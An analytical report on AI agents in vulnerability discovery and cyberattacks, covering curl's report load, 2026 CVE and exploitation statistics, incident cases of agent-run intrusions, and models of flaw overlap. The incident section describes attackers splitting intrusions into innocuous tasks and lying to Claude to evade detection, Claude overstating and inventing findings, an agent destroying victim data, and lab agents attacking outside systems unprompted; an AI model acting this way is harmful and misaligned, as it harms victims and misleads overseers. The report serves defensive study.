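A company with large computing resources can produce 45 reports overnight that volunteers then have to read, and there is a strong argument that this is unfair. Finders can do more than send reports. Aisle's searches have led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other group's or person's, and its employees have also contributed several dozen changes to the program. Stenberg describes the experience as entirely positive.

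Others expect AI to reduce the work so much that the division of labour matters less. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, told NPR that kernel maintainers were overworked before AI and that Mythos Preview "just makes their lives a lot better". HackerOne is developing an agent that finds and repairs flaws with less human help. If they are right, AI companies can help maintainers most by giving them access to their tools. Zemlin spoke in April 2026, when the maintainers had only begun experimenting with the model, and his foundation was a partner in Anthropic's programme. Stenberg's account of the following months shows that better tools can also create much more work.

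Patches from outsiders may also save maintainers little work, because writing the fix is often the easy part. Stenberg told NPR that once his team agrees a problem is real, fixing it usually takes little time, and that the effort goes into everything before that. A patch does not settle whether a strange behaviour is a vulnerability. Some of the patches in OSS Scanner's reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Maintainers also have to understand any patch they accept, because they may have to maintain it for decades.

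The figures from Patch the Planet nevertheless suggest that maintainers are much more likely to fix a flaw when they are given a patch. Maintainers merged 69% of the project's 679 patches. If each patch dealt with one finding, they had fixed only about 34, or 2%, of the 1,439 findings without patches. The engineers may have written patches first for the clearest or most serious flaws, which maintainers would have been more likely to fix anyway. That could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

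Funding would help maintainers both judge reports and fix flaws. Stenberg asked for funding in May, when curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and wrote in the same post that he did not expect anything significant to change.

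## What public vulnerability records show

Maintainers can describe only their own projects, so researchers use public records, which cover software worldwide, to check whether the surge of reports at curl is part of a wider change. Lbath and colleagues compared a decade of these records with the effects that AI companies, maintainers and government agencies expected agents to have. The number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the typical delays before a fix and before an attack hardly changed.

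### Who writes the records

The CVE list is the largest of these sources. Software makers, open-source projects, security companies and other authorised issuers add a record when they disclose a flaw. A record usually has a severity score from 0 to 10 and may name the finder. The record's date can be months after someone found the flaw, and issuers still register old flaws. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, reports that 17% of the records published in 2025 carried an identifier from a different year.

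The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. It adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack, and gives federal civilian agencies a deadline to deal with it, as 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* explains. The first attack may have come much earlier than the date CISA added the flaw.

Lbath and colleagues studied repair times using data from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme of the security company Trend Micro. The programme buys flaws from researchers, passes them to the software's makers and gives the makers 120 days to produce a fix. Its advisories list the dates of the report and the release.

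Exploit-DB, Metasploit and many pages on GitHub collect published code for exploiting known flaws. In 2025, VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of that year's flaws. AI-generated code, some of which does not work, accounted for much of the growth in published exploits. Published code is a poor sign that a flaw has been attacked, since about a quarter of the year's flaws had published exploits, but attackers are known to have used only about 1% of the year's flaws.

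### What rose in 2026

Issuers published 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. By 18 November the year's total had passed 100,000, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). FIRST, an international association of security teams, had forecast 66,000 for the whole year (DefectDojo, *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September*, 2026).

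Records increased for every class of flaw and from about two-thirds of the largest issuers, but six issuers accounted for two-thirds of the increase: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, that number had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew only 1.6-fold, although they had been growing faster than vendors' records since 2022. Lbath and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

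The share of records with a critical or high severity rating (a score of 7 or more) also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. It rose within the same issuers and the same types of flaw, so a change in who publishes records cannot explain the increase. But part of the increase continues an older trend. If the mix of issuers is held at its 2025 level, the share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in the latest months.

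Records that name an AI system as the finder had about the same share of severe flaws as other records from the same issuers. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a Google analysis in which AI-found flaws were more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Both results can be right, because remote code execution is only one of the things that can make a flaw severe.

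Lbath and colleagues also found a sharp rise in records of severe flaws that had been in the code for at least ten years. Between July and October 2026, issuers published such records at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025. The range covers the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Most of the increase followed the general rise in records, but the share of old flaws among records with a known age also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. The age is known for most kernel flaws but only 2% to 3% of the others, so the result covers a small part of all software.

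The number of credited finders grew 2.6 times, from 3,987 to 10,326, while the number of records that name a finder grew 2.1 times. Finders with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. Agents that let untrained people find flaws would produce this pattern, but so would publicity that drew in more skilled people. The count uses the name in each record, so someone who adopts a new nickname counts as a new finder.

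### Delays before fixes and attacks

In a sample of 1,417 Zero Day Initiative advisories, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series, but that quarter's data covers six weeks and only 28 fixed flaws.

The steady median may partly reflect the 120-day limit, which gives vendors a date to work towards. The median also leaves out flaws that vendors have not fixed. No advisory in the sample credits an AI system, so the result mainly shows that the large number of AI-found flaws has not yet slowed the repair of other flaws.

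Attack times were just as steady. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay before listing has been 2 to 5 days every year since 2022. CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record. Public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, later than the 1 to 2 days seen from 2020 to 2025.

Selecting different flaws from the same catalogue can produce a different trend. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows the median time to listing falling from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. With a median of 8.5 days, the mean could not exceed about 49 if every flaw were listed within 90 days, so a mean of 61 shows that some took longer. Rapid7 must therefore have included late listings that Lbath and colleagues left out.

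The number of known attacks grew, but more slowly than the number of records. CISA had added 324 flaws to its catalogue by 27 November 2026, compared with 224 by about the same date in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). Additions from September to November doubled, from 58 to 118, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month*. In VulnCheck's larger catalogue, the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026). The ratio could rise again, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication.

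### Why Mandiant and VulnCheck report different trends

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, has published much more alarming figures for the average time to exploit a flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 44 in 2020 and early 2021, and to 32 in 2021 and 2022, according to Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. In 2023 it was 5 days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 for 2025. A negative figure means that, on average, attacks begin before the patch is available.

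VulnCheck's main series is close to flat. Attackers had exploited 23.6% of its newly listed flaws by the day of the CVE record in 2024 and 29.0% in 2025, as Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 2026*. In the first half of 2026 the share was 23.4%. The sources start the clock at different moments and include different flaws:

| Source | Clock starts | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
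| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | Those CISA listed within 90 days of the record | Median of 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |
| Mandiant | Patch release | Those Mandiant tracks as exploited, including zero-days | Average down from 63 days to −7 |
| VulnCheck | CVE record | Flaws of any age with new evidence of exploitation | 23% to 29% exploited by the day of the record; median down from 120 days in 2025 to 80 |

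An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws in one year, one of them 20 days before its patch and the others 1, 3, 4 and 62 days after. The next year, they exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and the others 1, 3, 4 and 17 days after. The average time from patch to exploitation falls from 10 days to −7. But in both years the median is 3 days, and attackers exploit one flaw in five before its patch.

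Mandiant's average fell in 2023 partly because zero-days rose to 70% of the sample, from 62% in 2021 and 2022. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* explains that attackers also exploited n-days sooner after disclosure. Agents cannot have caused most of the fall, because the average had dropped to 5 days before language models were finding flaws in real software. In *M-Trends 2026*, the announcement of Mandiant's annual report, Kutscher (2026) writes that the company does not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

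VulnCheck's median nevertheless fell by a third, apparently because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller part of the total. Their share fell from 36% in 2025 to 30% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The share of flaws with evidence of exploitation before the record or within 31 days of it barely changed, from 38% to 39%.

The same counts contain one possible sign of faster attacks on n-days. For 80 flaws in all of 2025 and 75 in six months of 2026, evidence of exploitation appeared 1 to 31 days after the record was published. Attackers building exploits from patches would cause such a rise, but so would issuers publishing records sooner, because some attacks that used to come before the record would now come after it.

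Google's researchers also think the recent growth in attacks comes from n-days. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that they counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They think attackers may find it easier to have language models study patches than to search for new zero-days.

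### How much of the rise is due to AI?

In the first ten months of 2026, 2,290 CVE records named an AI system or its operator as the finder, up from 268 in 2025. These made up 2.4% to 2.8% of all CVE records in each quarter. If the figures are taken literally, AI accounts for about 4% of the increase in all CVE records.

The true share must be higher, because only 43% of 2026's records name any finder, and a company that scans its own code has little reason to credit the scanner. Stenberg believes AI played a part in all of the hundreds of recent reports at curl. Publication also lags behind discovery. Anthropic had announced more than 23,000 findings, but by the middle of the year Garrity could trace only 126 CVE records to them.

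The share of records that credit AI tools hardly changed during 2026, although the monthly number of records nearly quadrupled. If AI had produced most of the extra records and finders had kept naming their tools as often, that share should have risen. Finders may have stopped mentioning tools that have become ordinary, or the extra records may have come mainly from vendors that rarely name their tools. Causes other than AI may also have contributed more to the increase than headlines suggest.

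| Possible cause of the rise | Evidence for it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find more flaws | Owners' records grew fastest, and more old flaws appeared | Records that name the tool; a comparison of vendors that adopted agents early and late |
| Issuers register more of the flaws they know about | Six issuers supplied two-thirds of the rise, and VulnCheck deliberately expanded its issuing | Discovery dates, and counts under unchanged rules for issuing records |
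| More people are looking | Most credits went to first-time finders | A survey of the tools that new finders used |
| New software contains more flaws | Attackers are exploiting a growing number of AI products | The age of the flaws in a broad sample of records |
| Conventional tools have improved | The rise covers every class of flaw | Runs of the same tools with and without a language model |

Several of these causes can operate together, since many of the new finders probably use agents. The available evidence suggests that two of them are not the main cause. New software cannot explain ten-year-old flaws, at least in the code that researchers can date. Looser rules for registering flaws should have brought in more minor ones, but the share of severe flaws rose.

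The timing fits AI better. At the end of June, records were running only 49% above the previous year, according to Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026). Growth accelerated from July, when the usual 90-day embargo would have expired for the first flaws that Anthropic's partners found with Mythos Preview. AI is therefore probably the largest single cause, but no one can yet reliably estimate its share.

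### Two readings of the unchanged attack times

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why attacks have not come sooner. Defenders may have dealt with more findings, and more severe ones, at the same pace as before. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using agents on a large scale, or may be using them in ways that the catalogues miss.

The steady repair times at the Zero Day Initiative support the first explanation, as do the extra fixes that large vendors have shipped for their own code. But maintainers have left most reports sent in bulk unfixed, and a released fix protects only those who install it. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report which found that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, leaving many targets for attackers who wanted to use n-days.

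Attackers might also have little economic incentive to use agents to find flaws, since cheaper exploits matter less to someone who can already log in with a stolen password. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that attackers have other ways in, citing Verizon figures from 2025 in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with stolen or misused login details and 16% with phishing.

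The catalogues miss some attacks. In 2025, CISA listed 245 newly exploited flaws and VulnCheck listed 884. VulnCheck also runs real but deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, these machines recorded attacks through 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were in CISA's catalogue.

Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find. This 1.3% rate is about the same as the rate for all flaws, which suggests that published AI-found flaws have not been unusually useful to attackers. The count excludes any flaws that attackers found with their own agents and kept secret.

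Faster attacks could also be hard to see in CISA's dates. The median delay was already only a few days, and it depends on when someone notices an attack and tells CISA. If an attacker built an exploit in 12 hours instead of three days, CISA might still list the flaw on the same date.

The series on attack times also ends early, because Lbath and colleagues included only records published up to mid-July 2026 to leave time for attacks to come to light. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August, after that cutoff, and CISA's additions doubled in the autumn. GLM 5.3 is the open-weight model that built exploits for six Firefox versions.

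## Reported attacks that used agents

Public vulnerability records seldom show whether an attacker used an agent. Incident reports can show this, because investigators sometimes recover both the attacker's instructions and the actions that followed. Each report covers one operation, and the strength of its evidence depends on how the investigators observed the attack and how clearly they could separate the agents' work from the attacker's.

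### An espionage campaign on a monitored service

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

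The attackers built a harness that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. They also lied to the model about the purpose of the work. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, so dividing the work helped hide the attack as well as organise it, but the sustained pattern of activity eventually revealed the attack.

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from studying a target to attacking it, using stolen login details to go deeper into a network, and deciding which data to take. In one example, agents spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval.

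The 80% to 90% figure is based on the speed, number and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. By that measure, an agent will always seem to do most of the work, even if a person makes every important decision. The figure is good evidence that a few people could run many intrusions at once, but it does not show that the agents could have run the campaign without people.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results, as curl's maintainers had to check bug reports. Anthropic considered Claude's errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

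Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude. The company suggests that attackers could probably use other companies' models in the same way, which is plausible, but this case provides no evidence for it.

### Criminal campaigns against online shops

A year later, criminals were delegating much more of the work to agents. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Gambit reconstructed from the operator's server. The attacks began in July 2026. Between 10 and 15 September, the operator launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Over the whole campaign, the operator stole details of at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards from two companies and placed card-stealing code on five companies' websites.

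Nearly all the work ran on three open-source harnesses. The operator typed 1,951 prompts over 260 sessions, an average of 7.5 per session. Most were short orders to start an attack, pursue a general aim or follow up a successful break-in. The agents chose their own route into each company, and the routes mostly differed.

The $25 in the title is the average cost of scanning a target for weaknesses, whether or not the attack succeeded. Individual scans cost between $3 and $79. If about one attack in four succeeded, as the September figures suggest, scanning would cost roughly $100 per compromised company, which is still very little compared with the value of the stolen card details.

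Leaving agents unattended also caused damage that probably did not help the operator, since someone who plans to steal card numbers from a shop for months has little reason to disrupt the shop. In at least one case, an agent's post-attack cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data.

Gambit found some of the stolen data on the server and confirmed that some of the victims' websites contained the card-stealing code. For other break-ins, it relied on logs and on the agents' claims, since the claims it could check were mostly accurate. Claude often exaggerated in 2025, so some of the 27 may be wrong. But the records of 57 of the 105 attacks had been deleted, and Sela expects the true number of victims to be higher.

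A second case had more independent checking. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used agents to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. A researcher at the security company NorForge had watched the attacks through a control panel that the hacker left open to the internet. Reuters identified the victims through its own examination of the hacker's activity. Deere told Reuters it had taken steps to deal with the incident. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

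*One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agents tried more than 1,200 sites, so they got into roughly 8%. An attacker who does not care which sites he breaches can easily accept that rate. Attack reports rarely include the number of attempts, as this one does.

The same person or group may be behind both campaigns, so the two should not simply be added together. Both operators wrote in Chinese, targeted online shops and used Cairn, an open-source harness for testing security.

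### From single steps to a whole pipeline

Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes a quarterly report on how attackers use AI, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. As of the September 2026 edition, the group had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. Google reported one in the next edition, on 16 November.

Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that investigators found the framework on an exposed server. The framework turned patches for popular web applications into exploits and ran them with no human involved. Researchers had already shown in the laboratory that models could build exploits from patches, but they worked on isolated copies of the software.

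The server also held data stolen from victims, which shows that the operator was carrying out real attacks. The data is weaker evidence that the AI system stole it, because the server also held conventional attack scripts. Many of the victims were French media, entertainment and education websites, so the operator may have chosen the targets, even if no one directed the steps between a patch and an attack.

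Otto (2026) repeats Google's claim that Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Anthropic had already called its 2025 case the first documented attack that ran largely without human intervention at scale, and Gambit described the agents in the case it reported as almost entirely unattended. Whether the attack Google reported was the first depends on how much human involvement "fully automated" allows.

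In other cases, investigators had to infer the use of AI from the result. In May 2026 Google found a zero-day exploit that criminals had probably built with an AI model and planned to use against many victims at once, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). Riley describes a campaign against users of PaperCut's print-management software four days after two flaws were disclosed. It hit hundreds of organisations, and the security company GreyNoise believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits.

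Security researchers had used language models to build working exploits for the same flaws within a day of the disclosure, before the campaign began. The PaperCut case therefore shows that both attackers and researchers were using models for this work. It provides little evidence of how much the attackers' models contributed, because a skilled person could also have built an exploit in four days.

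### One goal and about 48 hours

On 8 September, an operator began using agents to attack university servers in East Asia. Amazon's investigators discovered the operator's Cairn server two days later and published their findings on 20 November. Because the server required no login, they could read the operator's instructions and the agents' output, including a full account of the failures.

The operator gave the agents a list of server addresses and one goal, to gain control of a machine. The agents divided that goal into tasks, chose the order and changed their plans as they learned more. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, quotes Amazon as saying they did this "without the operator choosing each next step". The campaign lasted about 48 hours.

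Most of the agents' attempts failed. On one university's database, they took 148 actions over about 16 hours without gaining control. According to KBY Technologies' news item *Amazon*, they first tried known attacks on that kind of database. When these failed, they tried another service on the same machine, then used a neighbouring database to learn about the internal network, and finally tried to guess passwords. A separate attempt on another university server lasted more than six hours. The agents collected about 80 real usernames from public pages and tried more than 30,000 combinations of names and passwords, but none worked.

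Hackers' AI agents compromised an open-source application for labelling medical images. The agents mapped the application's structure, identified a suspicious feature and tested it. About 11 minutes after they began mapping, they could write files to the server. In a later session they took full control of it. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that the agents had found a previously unknown flaw.

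During the 16 hours they spent on the database, the agents changed methods several times and used what they learned about one service to approach another, whereas some agents in controlled tests simply repeat a failed action. But they were slow to conclude that the target was a poor one. They took 148 recorded actions, an average of one every six and a half minutes, though one recorded action may have included many smaller steps. A human intruder would probably have moved on sooner, but an operator who is asleep loses little by letting agents continue.

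The agents probably succeeded on the third target because it was a specialised research tool, which had received much less scrutiny than common databases. Attackers have studied those databases for years, and the agents mostly tried known methods. Tests on heavily reviewed software had not shown how much faster agents might find flaws in less-studied programs. The 11 minutes in this case are one data point, but they don't establish a typical time, because they come from the target that happened to be vulnerable. The two failed attempts took more than 22 hours.

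The third target also gave clearer feedback, because a file either appeared on the server or did not, whereas a failed login showed only that one combination was wrong.

The agents found the first way in by themselves, but the human operator chose the original targets and decided where to take the attack next. After the agents found the flaw, the operator gave them a connection into a second university. Amazon infers that the operator had reached that university through the same flaw in another copy of the application.

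Independent parties have confirmed that the flaw was real and that someone had used it. The application's maintainers fixed it, and on 23 November CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. But the claim that agents found the flaw without help is based on Amazon's reading of the server's records. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the attacker had links to China, based on the language of the prompts, the time settings and the choice of targets.

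CISA's entry appeared more than ten weeks after the agents used the flaw, an example of how late the catalogue can record an attack.

### How cases come to light

Investigators saw these operations because the attackers either used a monitored service or left their own systems open, and investigators could see different things in each case.

| Case | What investigators could examine | What they could not see or establish |
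|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The attackers' use of Claude | Their use of other models |
| Gambit, September 2026 | The operator's server and some victims' websites | Deleted records of 57 attacks |
| NorForge and Reuters, October 2026 | An open control panel | How much data the hacker stole |
| Google, November 2026 | An exposed server with tools and stolen data | Operators who secured their servers |
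| Amazon, November 2026 | The instructions and full history on an open server | Similar campaigns behind a login |

A company that monitors its own model can detect an attack while it is happening, but will miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. It may also see only part of an operation. Gambit's operator used models from three companies, so none of them could have reconstructed the whole campaign from its own records. Investigators can learn much more from an attacker's open server, including about failed attempts that victims may never have noticed, but only if the attacker was careless enough to leave one exposed.

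Much of the 2026 evidence concerns Cairn because its control panels were often left exposed. According to *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), NorForge began searching for exposed panels after reading Gambit's report and found that Cairn's were among the most often neglected. The search identified more than 20 panels that were probably in malicious use. Fourteen of these appeared to belong to one group and together held over 1,100 attack projects, so the numbers of panels and projects don't show how many attackers there were.

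NorForge also found panels belonging to legitimate security testers, where anyone could see their clients' weaknesses. Testers and attackers can use the same tool, and the difference is whether the system's owner gave permission, which an observer cannot tell from the agent's actions alone.

All the malicious activity that Snorre saw appeared to be financially motivated. He assumed that state-sponsored attackers would know how to protect their panels, in which case the search would have missed them. The server Amazon found suggests that this assumption may not always hold, since Amazon says Cairn is now used for espionage as well as crime.

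Published cases may also make agents look clumsier than they are when attackers use them carefully. Google's investigators found that unrestricted agents leave many traces, which for now makes the tools easier to detect. More than 30,000 failed logins are one example. An attacker who limits the number of attempts, checks the agent's choices and secures the server is less likely to appear in any report.

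The companies that publish these reports have a commercial interest in them, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), for example, presents its November findings alongside a product that uses its Gemini models for defence. Some confirmation exists, and the evidence that attackers use agents does not depend on any one company. Reuters identified victims itself, and by late November the FBI had issued a warning about another attack tool, Artex. Greig reports that investigators had linked Artex to attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, and that Microsoft said Chinese state-backed attackers had used it against the software company ConnectWise.

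Agents being tested at several laboratories have also attacked outside systems without being told to.

None of these cases shows how common such attacks are. Suppose investigators find 20 malicious control panels left open, each belonging to a different operator. If one operator in ten leaves a panel open, there are about 200 operators, but if one in a thousand does, there are about 20,000. Investigators cannot tell which number is closer, because nobody knows how many operators secured their panels.

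Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. Google had seen no fully autonomous pipeline by early September and reported one in November, but Gambit's operator had been running nearly unattended attacks since July. Some of the apparent change between Google's two reports may therefore reflect what investigators had found. After Gambit's report, investigators also knew where to look for exposed Cairn panels, so the number of known cases would have risen even if attacks had not become more common.

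## Models of the balance between attackers and defenders

Counting known attacks cannot show whether agents help attackers or defenders more, because nobody knows how many attacks go undetected. Researchers have also studied the question theoretically by asking how many flaws software contains and how quickly each side finds or removes them. Several of these arguments predate language models, and some of their assumptions no longer fit what agents can do.

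### Sparse or plentiful flaws

Schneier (2014) argued in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* that the value of repairing a flaw depends on how many others remain. If flaws are sparse, each repair removes a significant share of an attacker's opportunities. If they are plentiful, two searchers will mostly find different ones, so a repair barely slows a criminal looking for another.

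Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but that some were easier to find than others. He still favoured repairing almost all of them, because different people tend to find the same easier ones at about the same time. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for two years until two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

By contrast, the security researcher Dan Geer said in a 2014 keynote, reproduced by Kill Screen, that he believed flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, by offering ten times any competing bid, and then publish them. He said that removing one flaw is a clear improvement if there are only six, but has no detectable value if there are six thousand. He added that machine-written software might change his analysis, though he could not say in which direction.

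Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) took a middle position, arguing that flaws are sparse in programs that experts have searched hard, such as Chrome, but that the world has an enormous amount of other code, which changes fast. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) went further and argued that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws.

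The 948 flaws that OpenAI's agents confirmed in the Linux kernel are evidence against the idea that heavily searched programs have few flaws left. Geer could reply that 948 is still a finite number and that finding them was cheap. His plan always depended on software makers being able to repair the flaws the government bought.

Geer (2019) gives another version of the scarcity argument, citing the security expert Dave Aitel's view that exploitable flaws are common but people who can turn them into working attacks are rare. This assumption has become less plausible now that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training have used Mythos Preview to get a complete exploit overnight.

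### How much do two searchers overlap?

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. A defender finds each one with probability 30% and an attacker with probability 20%, and one side's success on a flaw makes the other's no more likely. The defender finds about 300 and the attacker about 200, with about 60 on both lists. The defender therefore already knows 30% of what the attacker has found. In general, if the defender finds each flaw with probability *p*,

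share of the attacker's finds that the defender already knows = *p*

The result does not depend on the total number of flaws. With 10 flaws instead of 1,000, the share would still be 30%, but the attacker would have one or two flaws left to use instead of 140. A small overlap is therefore poor evidence that flaws are plentiful, because it may only mean that the defender has not searched very well.

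The rule fails when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 flaws are easy, and each side independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 5% of the rest. Each side then finds 135 flaws, or 13.5% of the total, and the two sides have about 83 of these in common. The defender therefore knows about 62% of the flaws the attacker finds, rather than the 13.5% the rule predicts.

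When attackers and defenders use the same model, agents probably increase the overlap between the flaws each side finds, since separate runs of one model find many of the same flaws. An attacker with a better model can find many flaws that the defender hasn't found. If an attacker had GPT-6 Cyber's 948 kernel exploits and the defender had only the 166 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited, the defender would know at most 18% of the attacker's list. Attackers can also reduce the overlap by searching code that defenders neglect.

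The same arithmetic can run backwards to estimate how many flaws exist. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, borrowed the method from biologists who count frogs by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

estimated total = first catch × second catch ÷ number in both

If someone marks and releases 41 frogs, then catches 62 and finds marks on 6 of them, the pond holds about 424. For software, Geer suggested that three or more independent teams test the same program. But this estimate is also unreliable when some flaws are easier to find than others. In the example with 100 easy flaws, two teams that each found 135, with 83 in common, would put the total at about 220 when the true number is 1,000. Geer mentions a partial remedy from earlier work on design reviews, which is to group flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. Agents make it practical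 to repeat searches often enough to try this, although runs of the same model may all miss the same flaws.

### RAND's 5.7%

Ablon and Bogart (2017) made the best-known measurement of overlap in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation. They obtained records of 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY. For each year, they calculated the share of the group's secret flaws that other people had found and published, after discarding those that were already public. The median annual share was 5.76%. Over 90 days, a common embargo length, the median was 0.87%. When they discarded nothing, the share over the whole 14 years was 40%.

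The 5.7% figure looks low even against RAND's other results. A quarter of the exploits became publicly known within about a year and a half, whereas a steady rate of 5.7% a year would have exposed less than 9% in that time. RAND also estimated an average life of 6.9 years, which implies that 13% to 14% become public each year if the rate is constant. The estimates differ partly because the survival analysis left out exploits whose status was uncertain or which ordinary code changes had disabled. The 5.7% figure is also a median, so a few years with unusually high rates hardly affect it.

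Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate of rediscovery in different records. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had more than one finder, as did 10.8% of those in Chrome and 21.9% of those in Android. In both products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws from public researchers and use different methods, which would keep the overlap low. They acknowledge that a low rate can mean that flaws are either dense or very hard to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the data set is small and possibly unusual, and that it measures how often flaws become public. If an intelligence agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, the figures would not include that discovery.

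Both studies also predate agents. Cases like the PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks in 2026 should become more common when many people point similar models at the same code. More frequent rediscovery makes a secret flaw less valuable to an attacker, because a defender is more likely to remove it, but it also makes slow repairs more dangerous.

### Does repair use up the supply?

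If flaws are finite and repairs remove them, later searches should find fewer. Geer describes a way to measure this. Suppose one search removes 78 flaws and a second search with the same effort removes 57. If each search catches the same share of what is there,

starting number = 78² ÷ (78 − 57) ≈ 290

If the second search also found 78, there would be no sign that the supply was shrinking.

Eric Rescorla looked for such signs in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, a 2004 workshop paper. The usual case for finding flaws is that well-meaning people can fix them before criminals exploit them. That case is weaker if criminals would not have found the same flaws, since publishing a flaw also exposes everyone who has not installed the fix. In a summary of his results on the news site Slashdot, Rescorla, posting as ekr, wrote that researchers did not seem to be making "much of a dent" in the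 total number of flaws. According to Geer, Rescorla concluded that it was better to fix flaws quietly than publicly.

*Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, was more hopeful. It found that people discovered flaws at a declining rate under consistent management. Ablon and Bogart report that the density of known flaws ranged from zero to 0.033 per thousand lines of code.

Twenty years later, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems in OpenBSD. The earlier decline was real, but it reflected what people could find with the methods of the time. Pesoli and colleagues warn that a flaw's age does not show that it was hard to find or that it is dangerous. Private exploit developers may have known about an old, unrepaired flaw for years.

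*Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that, with a given fuzzer, twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in a fixed time takes exponentially more machines. If every extra bug required twice as many machines, a thousand times as many would find only about ten more bugs. This favours whoever searches first. A defender who does so can fix the flaws that are easy to find, leaving an attacker with those that are harder to find.

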